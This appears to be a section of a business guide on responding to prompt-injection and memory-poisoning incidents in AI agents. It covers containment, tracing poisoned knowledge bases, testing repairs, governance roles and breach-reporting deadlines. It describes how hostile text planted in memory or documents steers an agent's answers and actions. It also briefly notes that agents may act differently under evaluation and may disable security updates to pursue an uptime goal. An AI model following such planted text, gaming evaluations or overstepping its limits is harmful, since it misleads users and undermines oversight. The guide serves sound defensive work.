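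Several people can do these jobs at once, but nobody should close the session or delete the agent before someone has saved the context, because some software keeps it only while the session is open. NIST treats the collected data as evidence even when prosecution is unlikely, so the team should record who copied what and when.

Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* sets a target of at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to learn the cause. An agent can search an archive and send an email in seconds, well within that hour, so the company should prepare a way to switch off each agent's tools and decide who has the authority to use it before an incident occurs. If a supplier hosts the assistant, the quickest option may be to disconnect it from the company's mail and files.

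Some containment measures can run automatically. NIST suggests configuring security software to isolate affected systems and authorising suppliers to contain certain attacks for the company, while letting responders act manually too. For example, software could suspend the agent's email tool whenever someone tries to use a decoy credential from the contract archive. A false alarm would delay some emails, but an employee could send urgent ones by hand.

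NIST warns that leaving the agent running to see what the attacker does next delays containment and can let the attacker reach other systems. It advises discussing this option with the legal department first. Waiting often gains less after a prompt attack, since responders may already have the attacker's text and can run it on an isolated copy of the agent.

### Why restarting the session is not enough

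A restart gives the agent an empty context. If the hostile text was only in an email the agent read during the old session, the restart removes it from the context until the agent reads the email again. But the agent's memory is stored on disk, so the next session can load any hostile text saved there.

*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a memory poisoning attack on Quivr, an open-source assistant that can answer questions from stored documents and past conversations. The attacker sent a chat message containing misinformation, and Quivr saved the exchange in its chat history. When a user later asked about Nvidia's share price, Quivr retrieved the misinformation, added it to the prompt and gave a manipulated answer. In another case, a user asked Quivr to add a trusted website to a knowledge base without knowing that an attacker had altered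 the site. The harm came days later, when they asked about a topic on the altered page.

Restarting Quivr before the user asked the question would have made no difference in either case. A restart can also give false reassurance, because a poisoned agent may work normally until someone asks about the topic that triggers the attack.

Deleting the poisoned entry may not be enough. Quivr saves its own answers in the chat history, so a manipulated answer could influence later ones. Responders should check everything the agent stored after the poisoned entry arrived, including summaries and notes that repeat the false information in different words.

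### Tracing a poisoned knowledge base

To clean a knowledge base safely, responders need to know how the malicious content entered the system. Cai and colleagues define the "compromise entry point" as the call in the program's code that first brings in this content. If the log records which file the call loaded, responders can remove that file. If it doesn't, the developers at least know where to add logging before the next incident.

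The main example uses GPT-Researcher, an open-source application that collects information and writes reports. A user complained that one report contained incorrect information, although other reports were fine. The analyst had the report, the user's description of the task, the trajectory log and the application's source code.

There were three possible explanations: the model had invented the information, someone had manipulated a web page, or someone had poisoned the knowledge base. Cai and colleagues say the log was enough to rule out the first two, but they give few details. The log recorded links to web pages and requests to the model's provider. A company with only those records might struggle to rule out a manipulated page, particularly if the page had since changed.

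The analyst then searched the source code using taint analysis, which marks data that could be hostile and traces everywhere the program could send it. The search found 1,895 calls that could have brought in untrusted content.

The log helped very little at this stage. It contained lines such as "Starting research for", followed by the question. The analyst found the code that printed those lines and excluded any paths that couldn't lead there. This ruled out only about one in five, leaving 1,518 candidates, because the log recorded the agent's general activities, not the individual calls that carried them out. Checking the remaining paths by hand would have taken hours.

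#### How Origin narrows the search

Cai and colleagues built a tool called Origin to link the activities in the log to the application's code. It sorts the functions in that code into five groups: those that receive requests, those that plan and act, those that retrieve stored information, those that assemble prompts, and those that do none of these things.

The developers first label the functions that deal directly with outside sources or with the application's own stores. In GPT-Researcher, only 41 of 607 functions needed a label. Origin follows the data between functions and uses a set of rules to place the others. The analyst can then investigate as follows:

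1. The analyst asks Origin for paths along which stored information could reach a prompt and then affect an action. For the poisoned knowledge base, Origin returns 135 functions. Only eight of them retrieve stored information, and 64 plan or act.
2. The harm appeared in a PDF report, so the analyst searches the 64 for functions that write files. One of them creates PDFs.
3. Three of the eight retrieval functions look relevant. One loads local files, one loads files from the cloud, and one loads documents already in the computer's working memory. The user had said that the knowledge base was local, so the analyst chooses the first.
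4. The analyst asks Origin how data could get from the local file loader to the PDF. It returns four paths. One matches the incident, and it begins at the call that loads a knowledge document.

The first query cut the part of the data map the analyst might have to inspect to about 30 per cent of its full size. This is a fairer measure of the reduction than the fall from 1,518 candidates to 135 functions, which compares calls with functions.

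Even the correct entry point is only a line of code, so if the application didn't log the file's name, the analyst still has to find the poisoned document among those that passed through that line. Searching the files for the false claim or comparing them with an older copy could help.

#### Results and limits

Cai and colleagues investigated eight incidents in five open-source applications. The incidents included a document poisoned on disk, a hostile GitHub issue and a specification file that an attacker changed after one agent wrote it and before another read it. Using Origin, the analyst narrowed the possible entry points to the correct one every time, with two queries in five incidents and four in the other three. Origin first took up to about two minutes to analyse the code. Queries then took 6 to 89 milliseconds on average, depending on the application.

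Existing code analysis tools did much worse. Joern, CodeQL and Pysa were given the correct start and end points but confirmed the link between them in only one of 24 tests. They often lost track of data when a program saved it and read it back later, as happens in memory poisoning.

The eight successes are encouraging, but they come from the researchers' own use of the tool, so they don't show how quickly a company's security team would find the answer. Origin also made mistakes when grouping functions. Its precision, the share of group assignments that were correct, ranged from 70 to 88 per cent across the five applications. The analysts could work around these errors because they also read function names and used clues from the logs.

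Origin's main limitation for businesses is that it is for applications whose code fixes the order of the steps. Cai and colleagues exclude agents such as OpenClaw, where the model chooses its next step as it runs, because the code alone can't show which tool brought in the malicious content. Origin still worked on one application they tested that lets the model choose tools in a loop, SWE-agent, because the malicious content entered before the loop and the harm occurred after it.

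Origin also requires the source code, which customers of a hosted assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot don't have. For such an assistant, or for an agent that chooses its own steps, responders have to rely on a log that records the source of each item. They start with the £82 in the table and find the text in the context that contained it, then the tool call that retrieved that text. If the text came from memory, they look for the earlier session in which the agent wrote the note and check what the agent had read just before. They repeat this until they reach text from outside.

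Next, responders find every session that retrieved the same note and every action the agent took in those sessions. NIST warns that a superficial search for other affected systems can lead responders to underestimate an incident and let it continue elsewhere.

### Why one clean replay proves little

After fixing an ordinary software fault, responders can replay the input that caused the failure to confirm that the fix worked. Microsoft points out that this test can't confirm a fix to a model, because the same input can produce different outputs.

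Suppose responders run the hostile offer 200 times on a preserved copy of the old system and the attack works eight times, or 4 per cent. The table shows how often an unrepaired system would pass a test by luck if each run were independent:

| Runs without a successful attack | Chance that the unrepaired system would do this |
|---|---|
| 1 | 96% |
| 20 | 44% |
| 100 | 1.7% |
| 200 | 0.03% |

One clean replay is therefore very weak evidence here that something has changed, while 200 are strong evidence. Responders need to replay the attack on the old system first, because if it never works there either, clean runs on the new system are no evidence that the repair helped. This can easily happen when a supplier has updated the hosted model since the incident.

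Even 200 clean runs are evidence only that the repair stops that attack. Microsoft recommends testing repairs under varied conditions. For the procurement agent, testers could reword the hidden instruction, move it from the email to an attachment, or put it in the isolated copy's memory. They should also check that the agent can still compare normal offers.

Replaying a single request can still test the ordinary software around the model. If the repair blocks email to outside addresses, testers can send a request straight to the mail tool and check that the request is rejected. They need to test each outbound route, but not hundreds of times, because the rule doesn't depend on the model's output. Repairs that restrict access are therefore easier to verify than repairs that change the model's behaviour.

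### Restoring the system in stages

Microsoft divides the repair into three stages. In the first hour, the team limits the harm by blocking known hostile inputs and restricting access. Over the next 24 hours, it looks for related attacks and extends the protection to them. It then makes the permanent repair over days or weeks. After each stage, the team monitors the system and tests it further during a watch period. The team decides in advance what must be true before the period can end.

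The guidance draws on Microsoft's own incident response and includes no measurements of how well the stages work. Some of it is meant for companies that run their own models and filters. A business that rents a model usually can't retrain it, so it is more likely to make a permanent repair by changing permissions, tools or stored data.

NIST's recommendations on recovery fit this approach well:

| NIST recommendation | What it means for the procurement agent |
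|---|---|
| Check backups before using them | Look for the poisoned note and for later notes based on it |
| Fix the root cause before the system returns to use | Remove the access that let a supplier's text cause harm |
| Verify the restored system | Run the attack tests and some ordinary comparisons |
| Monitor it after restoration | Check the agent's work during a watch period |
| Use set criteria to declare the recovery complete | Name someone to confirm that the agent has met them |
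| Write an after-action report | Add the attack to the tests the company runs after every change |

Revision 3 also recommends that companies share lessons as soon as they find them, without waiting for recovery to finish. If the procurement team learns on the first day that hidden text in offers reaches the model, the people responsible for the invoice agent should hear about it that day.

#### Choosing a backup

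ASD's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) advises medium-sized businesses to keep backups that are recent, tested, and protected from unauthorised access, changes and deletion. If an attacker has planted a hostile note in an AI system's memory, the most recent backup may contain it too. For example, if the note arrived on 3 March and the company noticed it on 14 April, every backup made between those dates could include it. The company therefore needs several dated backups, and it can't safely choose which one to restore until investigators have found when the note arrived.

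Restoring the February copy would remove the note, along with six weeks of legitimate information. Responders could instead delete only the affected entries, which keeps the useful notes but depends on finding every bad one. NIST leaves it to the company to decide whether to restore everything or only the affected files. Selective deletion is reasonable if the logs show where each entry came from. Otherwise, it is safer to restore the older copy and add back what the business needs from documents it trusts.

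Restoring a backup doesn't undo what the agent did in other systems. Responders should use the log to list every email the agent sent and every payment or change it made since the hostile note arrived, then correct those they can. In the gym case, the agent could not restore the removed person to the waiting list. For the procurement agent, someone should also tell the head of purchasing which comparisons may be wrong, in case the company has based a decision on them. Any legal duty to notify people outside the company is a separate question.

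#### Giving the agent its access back

The procurement agent could regain its access in this order:

1. It works with invented offers on an isolated copy. It moves on when it has passed the attack tests and can still do its job.
2. It reads real offers but can't search the archive or send email. An employee checks every table against the original offers.
3. It can search the archive again and send tables to the head of purchasing, with approval for each email.
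4. It regains other access only if someone can explain why the job requires it.

Staged restoration tests the agent on real work while limiting the damage another attack could do. It can reveal problems that didn't appear in tests with the invented offers, such as an unusual file format. But a watch period without problems is only limited evidence that the agent is working correctly. If staff check 40 comparisons and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 7.5 per cent, by the rule of thumb for tests without failures.

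A watch period can also miss a poisoned note about something that rarely comes up. If the note concerns the annual cleaning contract, two weeks of chair comparisons won't trigger it. Testers should ask the restored agent about each topic the attacker's text mentioned, and about any supplier that would have benefited from the attack.

### A tabletop exercise

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented incident without touching live systems. Microsoft recommends at least one exercise a year with an AI scenario that includes an unfamiliar kind of harm or an unclear cause. Its page still refers readers to Revision 2 of NIST's guide, but a company should use Revision 3.

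The following exercise takes about 90 minutes. It needs someone from security, the person responsible for the procurement agent, a purchasing manager, a lawyer and someone who handles communications. A facilitator reads out each development and lets the group respond before continuing.

| Time | What the facilitator announces | What the group must decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | The agent's table lists a supplier's chairs at £82. The written offer says £118. | Is this an error, a shortcut or an attack? Which record would help to tell, and who can open it now? |
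| 15 minutes | The log shows that the price came from a note in the agent's memory. The agent has also emailed two contracts to an unfamiliar address. | Which tools do we suspend first? Who can do it, and how long will it take? Which credentials do we revoke? |
| 30 minutes | A colleague has restarted the agent. It handles the next request correctly, and the colleague wants to close the incident. | What evidence might the restart have destroyed? Which other agents use the same memory? |
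| 45 minutes | The note is six weeks old. The company keeps full logs for 30 days and memory backups for four weeks. | What can we still find out? Can we clean the memory, or do we have to rebuild it? Which earlier comparisons do we check? |
| 60 minutes | The AI supplier says it has improved its filter. One replay of the attack fails, and purchasing wants the agent back tomorrow. | Which tests must it pass first? What access can it have tomorrow, and how will purchasing manage without the rest? |

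The group spends the last 15 minutes writing down the questions it couldn't answer and giving each one an owner and a deadline. In this scenario, the company would probably have to keep its memory backups for longer, because all the ones it still has were made after the hostile note arrived.

The group should also try one part for real, on a test copy of the agent. Someone who didn't build the agent can disable its email tool, revoke its credential and retrieve the full log of its last run, noting how long each step takes. Microsoft's target requires only one containment action within the hour, and disabling the tool or revoking the credential would count. If that person can do neither in an hour, the company is unlikely to meet the target in a real attack.

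## Who in the business should decide what, and who outside must be told?

The manager who benefits from an AI system should accept its residual risk, within limits that the board sets. The security analyst on duty should be able to switch the system off without asking that manager first. Legal and privacy staff should decide who outside the company must be told about an attack. They need to start within hours, because some legal deadlines count nights and weekends.

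### Eight roles and their decisions

The table is for a company large enough to have a separate person or team for each role.

| Role | What it decides | What it needs to know | Usual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | How much harm from AI systems the company will tolerate, and which uses it forbids | The worst plausible loss from each important system | It hears how many AI projects there are, but not what they can reach |
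| Chief information security officer (CISO) | The minimum controls for each level of access | The inventory, test results and recent incidents | The project team asks for approval just before launch |
| Owner of the AI system | What the system is for, what access it needs, and whether to accept the residual risk | What an attacker could do with that access | Nobody is named, or the named person has changed jobs |
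| Developers | How software enforces the limits, and which changes need new tests | The threat model and the owner's list of permitted actions | They put a limit in the system prompt, where the model may ignore it |
| Security operations | When to declare an incident and suspend the system | Trajectory logs and a tested way to switch off each tool | They can see the alert but can't reach the switch |
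| Identity team | Which credentials each agent gets, and when they expire | Every system the agent uses, including suppliers' systems | The agent works through an employee's account |
| Procurement | Which suppliers to use, and on what terms | Where prompts go, who keeps them, and how fast the supplier reports a breach | The checks stop at the company named on the invoice |
| Legal and privacy | Whom to notify, and when | What data was involved, whose it was, and when the company found out | They hear about the incident after a deadline has started to run |

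Many of these decisions get made by default. A developer who connects an agent to the support mailbox may be thinking only about saving time, but the connection lets anyone with an email address try to attack the agent. In a procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, the organisation grants broad access "to reduce friction" and reviews it only at launch, and nobody is responsible for checking later whether the access is still justified.

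The system's owner should have that job. The owner should be a named person in the part of the business that uses the system, such as the head of purchasing for the procurement agent. A committee can advise, but it is harder to reach quickly than one person.

### Who accepts the residual risk

The owner is the best person to accept ordinary residual risk, because the owner's department gains from the system and can judge whether the gain is worth the risk. If the CISO accepts the risk instead, the department has little reason to give up access it doesn't need.

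Owners want their systems approved and may not understand how an attack would work. The CISO's team should therefore write the description of what could go wrong, and the CISO should be able to refer any decision to a more senior executive.

A company can use the size of the possible loss to decide who may accept a risk. For example, the owner might accept a risk of up to £50,000 and an executive up to £1 million, while only the board could accept anything larger. The figure should be the worst plausible loss, since nobody has good enough data to estimate how often attacks will succeed.

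Suppose the procurement agent can email the accounts department, which pays invoices of up to £50,000 without a second check. One false message about a supplier's bank details could cost £50,000, and several could cost more before anyone noticed. If accounts staff always phone the supplier on a known number before changing bank details, the likely loss falls sharply without any change to the AI system. The owner should look for such inexpensive changes before signing anything.

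The acceptance should be short enough to read in a minute. For the procurement agent it might say:

- **Access:** the agent reads suppliers' offers and searches the contract archive. Software lets it send only a table of numbers and dates, and only to the head of purchasing.
- **Remaining risk:** a hostile offer could make the agent report a wrong price for that supplier.
- **Other protection:** a buyer checks the winning offer against the written terms before signing.
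- **Accepted by:** the head of purchasing, until 30 June. The acceptance ends earlier if the agent gets a new tool, a new source of text or a new model, or if an attack succeeds.

The end date matters because the system will change. Without an end date, people may later assume that a signature for an agent that reads offers also covers an agent that places orders.

The owner doesn't have the authority to accept every risk. If the agent handles employees' medical records, a leak would harm the employees, and the company would still have a legal duty to protect the records, whatever the owner had signed. Boards can't delegate all their responsibility either. NIS2, the EU's cyber security directive for important sectors, requires an organisation's management body to approve and oversee its security measures. DORA, the EU's regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms, gives the management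 body ultimate responsibility for technology risk.

### Who may switch the system off at night

The analyst on duty should have written authority to suspend an agent's tools on reasonable suspicion. The analyst can tell the agent's owner at the same time but shouldn't need the owner's approval, because the agent can send out an archive of files before the owner responds.

Stopping an agent over a false alarm usually does little harm. If an analyst stops the procurement agent at 2 a.m., for example, its comparison of chairs arrives late. Managers should say in advance that they won't blame analysts for reasonable false alarms, because an analyst who expects blame will wait for more evidence before stopping an agent.

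Turning the system back on is a separate decision that rarely needs to be made at night. The owner and the security team should both agree to it after responders have run the necessary tests.

Stopping some systems suddenly is itself dangerous. An agent that schedules hospital transport or handles urgent payments needs a manual procedure that the night staff can start. The company can also prepare a partial off switch that blocks outside messages and deletions but still lets the agent read and display information. The system's owner should decide which to use before an incident and record the decision.

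To use this authority, the analyst needs an account that can disable the tools. A second person needs one in case the analyst is ill. If a supplier hosts the system, the analyst also needs the supplier's emergency number and a way to cut the connection from the company's side. A night-time drill will show whether any of these is missing.

### How a small firm can combine the roles

A firm with 12 employees can cover all eight roles with three people and some outside help:

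- **A director** sets the limits and accepts the larger risks.
- **The person who runs the relevant work**, such as the office manager, owns the AI system and chooses its supplier.
- **The IT lead or an outside IT provider** handles the controls, credentials, logs and switch-off.

The firm can arrange in advance to call an outside lawyer, and a cyber insurance policy may include one.

Even in a small firm, the person who wants the agent shouldn't be the only one who approves its risks, and at least two people should be able to switch it off. If one of them is an outside IT provider, the contract should say that the provider may switch it off at night without calling the director. Many support contracts cover only office hours, so the firm should check its own.

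A small firm can also avoid most of these decisions by using a more limited assistant. One that drafts text from what an employee pastes in, and cannot access the mailbox or send anything, needs far less supervision than an agent connected to all the firm's systems.

### How prepared companies are

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, produced with Accenture, is based on a survey of about 800 people, including many chief executives and security chiefs. The share whose organisations assess the security of AI tools before deploying them rose from 37 per cent in 2025 to 64 per cent.

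IBM's 2025 report on data breaches is less reassuring. Of the 600 organisations the Ponemon Institute studied for it, 63 per cent had no AI governance policy or were still writing one. IBM sells security products and paid for the research. All 600 organisations had suffered a breach, so they may also be worse prepared than companies in general.

The figures don't conflict, because they measure different things in different groups. A company can assess a tool carefully before launch and still have nobody responsible for it a year later. Having a policy doesn't prove much either. A more useful measure would be how long someone other than the developer takes to name an agent's owner and disable its email tool, which a company can measure for itself in an afternoon.

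### Should agents do sensitive work at all?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Yet they also note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and support "mission-critical capabilities". Ordinary office assistants that search a company's mail and files also exceed the recommended limit.

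One reason for the agencies' limit is that no one can prove much about an agent's safety. No supplier can rule out a successful prompt attack, and tests may make an agent look safer than it is because, the agencies warn, some agents behave differently when they are being evaluated. An agent can also do harm while pursuing a reasonable goal. In the agencies' example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts. A company that can't estimate the chance of a serious loss has good reason to keep the possible loss small. A simple limit also protects companies that lack the staff to design anything more elaborate.

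The agencies add that an agent may not be the best tool for a repetitive task. They suggest considering other solutions, including dropping work of little value. For example, if suppliers typed their prices and delivery dates into a web form, ordinary software could replace the procurement agent and produce the comparison table, leaving no language model to attack.

Supporters of wider access can reply that the limit rules out much of what makes agents useful, since an assistant can't summarise email without reading the mailbox. They can also argue that agents should be compared with the employees who do the work now, who fall for phishing, send files to the wrong address and misread prices. The publicly known harm from prompt attacks is still small, although companies may be hiding or missing some of it. And a ban may push staff towards unapproved tools, which the security team can neither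 restrict nor monitor.

Much of the disagreement is about whether "low-risk" refers to the data an agent can read or to what an attacker could achieve through it. An agent that searches the contract archive is high-risk by the first definition, but may be fairly safe by the second if software lets it send only a table of numbers to one colleague. The second definition is closer to how prompt attacks do damage. But it works only if the company has actually blocked the other routes an attacker could use, and the agencies warn that organisations often grant permissions too broadly at the design stage.

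The agencies' limit is therefore a sensible default. A company can reasonably go beyond it for a particular task if ordinary software blocks the worst outcomes, someone has tested those blocks, and a named owner has accepted the remaining risk. Reading contracts can meet these conditions, but paying invoices or deleting records based on a stranger's email can't unless a person or separate software checks each action.

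### When a prompt attack becomes reportable

The main reporting rules all depend on what happened to data, services, money or people, not on whether the attacker used a prompt. The table gives the rules that most often matter to businesses in the EU and to companies listed in the US.

| Rule | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU data protection law) | The organisation that decides how and why personal data is used, called the controller | A security breach that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | To the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware; to the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high |
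| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health, transport and digital services | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others | Early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that notification |
| DORA | Banks, insurers and most other financial firms | A "major" technology incident, judged by set criteria | Within 4 hours of classifying it as major and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware; an update within 72 hours of the first notification; a final report within a month of the update |
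| US securities rules | Companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | A cyber security incident that is material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider it important | Four business days after the company decides that it is material |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or a breach of fundamental rights | Usually 15 days after becoming aware, once the high-risk rules apply |

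#### Personal data

If an email assistant forwards a salary file to a stranger, the company has a personal data breach under GDPR. This is true even if the assistant used an employee's valid permissions, because the stranger had no right to the file. If a filter blocked the email, the company usually has nothing to report. Companies must keep an internal record of every personal data breach, including those they don't report.

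The only personal data in a leak of suppliers' chair prices may be the names and work addresses of sales staff. The risk to those people is probably low enough that GDPR doesn't require a report. The company may still have to tell the suppliers, because contracts often set their own confidentiality terms and deadlines.

The 72 hours start when the company becomes aware of the breach, which guidance from the European Data Protection Board treats as the moment when it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The company can carry out a short investigation first. If someone discovers a poisoned note six weeks after it arrived, the 72 hours start at the discovery. An unfinished investigation is no reason to miss the deadline, because the company can send what it knows and add the rest later. The UK's version of GDPR has the same 72-hour rule.

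In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving companies 96 hours to report to regulators, and requiring a report only when the risk to people is high. That proposal is separate from the 2026 changes to the AI Act. Companies should plan for 72 hours unless their lawyers confirm that the change has become law.

#### Disruption and financial firms

Under NIS2, an attack that makes an agent delete a hospital's appointment records is likely to be a significant incident, but one rude answer from a chatbot is unlikely to be. EU rules set more specific thresholds for some digital businesses, including cloud and managed service providers. An incident at one of these businesses counts as significant if it causes a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5 per cent of annual turnover, whichever is lower, or if someone steals the company's trade secrets. A cloud provider whose agent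 leaks a secret design may therefore have to report it even if its service never stops. NIS2 is a directive, so each country's law determines the details.

DORA has the shortest deadlines. Suppose a bank learns at 9 a.m. on Tuesday that an outsider has used its agent to read customers' files, and classifies the incident as major at 1 p.m. The first notification is due by 5 p.m. that day. If the bank sends it at 5 p.m., the update is due by 5 p.m. on Friday.

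One of DORA's criteria is successful, malicious and unauthorised access that may lead to data loss, where the incident affects critical services. It is unclear whether a prompt attack meets this criterion, since the attacker may never have logged in. But the attacker used someone else's access through the confused deputy, which looks like unauthorised access in substance. A bank's lawyers should settle their view before an incident, because four hours is too little time to debate definitions.

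#### Investors

The SEC's four-business-day disclosure deadline starts when a company decides that an incident is material. A company that decides on a Thursday has until the following Wednesday. The rule requires companies to make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident, so they can't put it off to gain time.

The rule also covers systems that a company uses but doesn't own, so it can apply to an attack on a supplier's AI service. Most prompt attacks known so far would probably not have been material for a large listed company, but one that exposed the terms of a planned merger might be.

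#### The AI Act's later dates

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, reports that an amendment in force since 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

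The Act's list includes software that screens CVs but not the chair-comparing agent. An employer using CV-screening software would have to inform the provider of a serious incident, and the provider would report it to the authorities. A single candidate getting an interview through hidden text probably wouldn't count as a serious incident. An attack that made the software reject every applicant of one nationality might, because it would infringe those applicants' fundamental rights.

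The delay affects only the AI Act. If a CV-screening system leaks applicants' details tomorrow, GDPR's 72 hours apply.

### What Notion knew, and when

A breach at Fireworks AI shows how hard these decisions are when the facts come from a supplier. Fireworks runs AI models for other companies, and its customers included Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents. In October 2026, attackers broke into Fireworks with stolen credentials. Nobody has linked the breach to a prompt attack, but the reporting problem would be the same if the attackers had used one.

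Fireworks discovered the first intrusion on 6 October and, between 7 and 9 October, notified the customers it considered affected, according to ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach*. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that attackers broke in again on 24 October through a cloud company that hosted some of Fireworks' development machines, reaching those machines and more customer data.

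Notion's part of the story begins nine days later. The table follows Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), with later developments from press reports.

| Date | What Notion learned | What Notion did |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 2 November, evening | Attackers had accessed a small set of data at Fireworks. It contained synthetic test data and no customer data. | Examined the data |
| 3 November | | Had disconnected its systems from Fireworks by the morning |
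| 4 November | | Deleted all its data at Fireworks |
| Friday 6 November | Attackers might have accessed customer data | Began another investigation |
| Sunday 8 November | Fireworks confirmed the final set of affected data, which included customers' chats with Notion's AI assistant | Analysed the data |
| Monday 9 November | | Contacted affected customers |
| 11 November | Some of the customers' messages contained keys to Notion's own service | Revoked those keys |
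| 12 November | | Updated its public timeline |
| By 17 November | Keys to other companies' services were exposed too | Disclosed this |

The entry for 11 November comes from Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026), and the last entry comes from Gonzales's *Notion Breach Fallout* (2026).

Notion told its customers quickly, one day after it knew which data the attackers had and three days after it first heard that customer data might be involved. A warning on 6 November would have given customers three more days to replace any passwords they had pasted into a chat. But Notion says that fewer than 1 per cent of its workspaces were affected, so warning everyone early would have needlessly alarmed many customers.

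The deletion on 4 November is more debatable. It protected the data from further intrusion, but it came four days before anyone confirmed what the attackers took. Notion could still examine the stolen chats because Fireworks gave it the data. A company in the same position should have the supplier preserve a sealed copy before deleting anything.

#### When the 72 hours would start

For chats in a business workspace, GDPR would normally treat the customer as the controller. Notion would be a processor, a company that handles data on the controller's behalf, and Fireworks would be a further processor. Fireworks must tell Notion of a breach, and Notion must tell the customer, each without undue delay. The customer's 72 hours to notify the regulator normally start when Notion informs it. A customer that heard from Notion on the morning of 9 November and found a reportable breach would have had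 until the morning of 12 November.

Those customers had to decide while the information was still changing. Notion first described the exposed chats as "unattributable", meaning no label showed their author or workspace. In the 12 November version, it said this was true only for "the vast majority" of affected workspaces. A customer that had decided not to report because of the earlier wording would have needed to reconsider.

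A chat without a label can also identify someone, for example if an employee pasted in a complaint with a person's name and address. Notion let affected customers retrieve their transcripts inside their workspaces. Each customer then needed someone in legal or privacy to read them and find out whom the chats concerned.

#### Where the time went

The published accounts don't establish which intrusion exposed Notion's chats. If it was the one on 24 October, Notion heard nothing for nine days, and 13 days passed before anyone told it that customer data might be involved.

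Delays like that matter because thieves work quickly. In Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), the security company Wiz describes two companies whose AI keys were stolen through other platforms that autumn. In both cases someone tested the keys within 30 minutes. Heavy use began on the fourth day in one case, with about 800,000 requests in 30 hours, and after seven days in the other. The two thefts led to more than $100,000 in charges at list prices. A warning within a day or two would still have come in time to prevent nearly all of that cost.

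In an earlier supplier breach, attackers got into Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used, on 9 November 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Warns of Mixpanel Data Breach Impacting API Users*, Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, and OpenAI announced the breach the next day. As with Notion, most of the delay came before the customer-facing company knew what the attackers had taken.

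Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut its connections immediately. Hindustan Times' *Uber confirms hackers stole US drivers’ personal information in third-party breach* (2026) reports that Uber's investigators had confirmed by 13 October that the attacker accessed drivers' personal information, but the letters to drivers are dated 10 November. Four weeks is a long time for people whose licence details have been stolen. Uber may have needed some of that time to work out who was affected, since the stolen files included images of licences. ITPro counted at least 16,236 affected drivers from the states that had published figures, while Inc. Russia puts the total at almost 150,000.

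Uber also said in its filing that its own monitoring alerts were on but did not trigger, because the attacker used valid credentials and data flows that the compromise of the supplier's system had made possible.

#### What to put in the contract

Fireworks first said it had no evidence of access to customers' datasets or personal information in the October breach, but later found that the attackers had reached billing information and, for some accounts, datasets and unfinished models, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. Such revisions are normal in an investigation, so it makes sense to ask suppliers for early warnings instead of waiting for certainty.

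According to Infobae, Notion said that Fireworks had agreed by contract not to keep Notion's data, but Notion's notice doesn't explain why the chats were on Fireworks' systems. Fireworks said that its service for running models keeps no data by default and showed no sign of compromise. Notion also used Fireworks to classify chats for its Insights feature, which showed administrators how their staff used AI, and the exposed chats came from that feature. The promise not to keep data may not have covered the classification work, or Fireworks may have broken the promise.

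Procurement can ask for terms that deal with these problems:

- The supplier gives notice within 24 hours of suspecting a breach, even if it doesn't yet know whose data is involved.
- The notice goes to an address and phone number that somebody answers at weekends. Notion got its two most important messages on a Friday and a Sunday.
- The supplier preserves the affected data and gives the customer a copy.
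- Any promise not to keep data names every service it covers, including testing and analysis.
- The supplier lists its own suppliers and passes on their breach notices.

A small customer may not be able to negotiate any of this with a large AI company. It can still subscribe to the supplier's security bulletins and decide in advance which kinds should lead it to replace its keys. Fireworks published its first bulletin on 9 October, more than three weeks before Notion disconnected.
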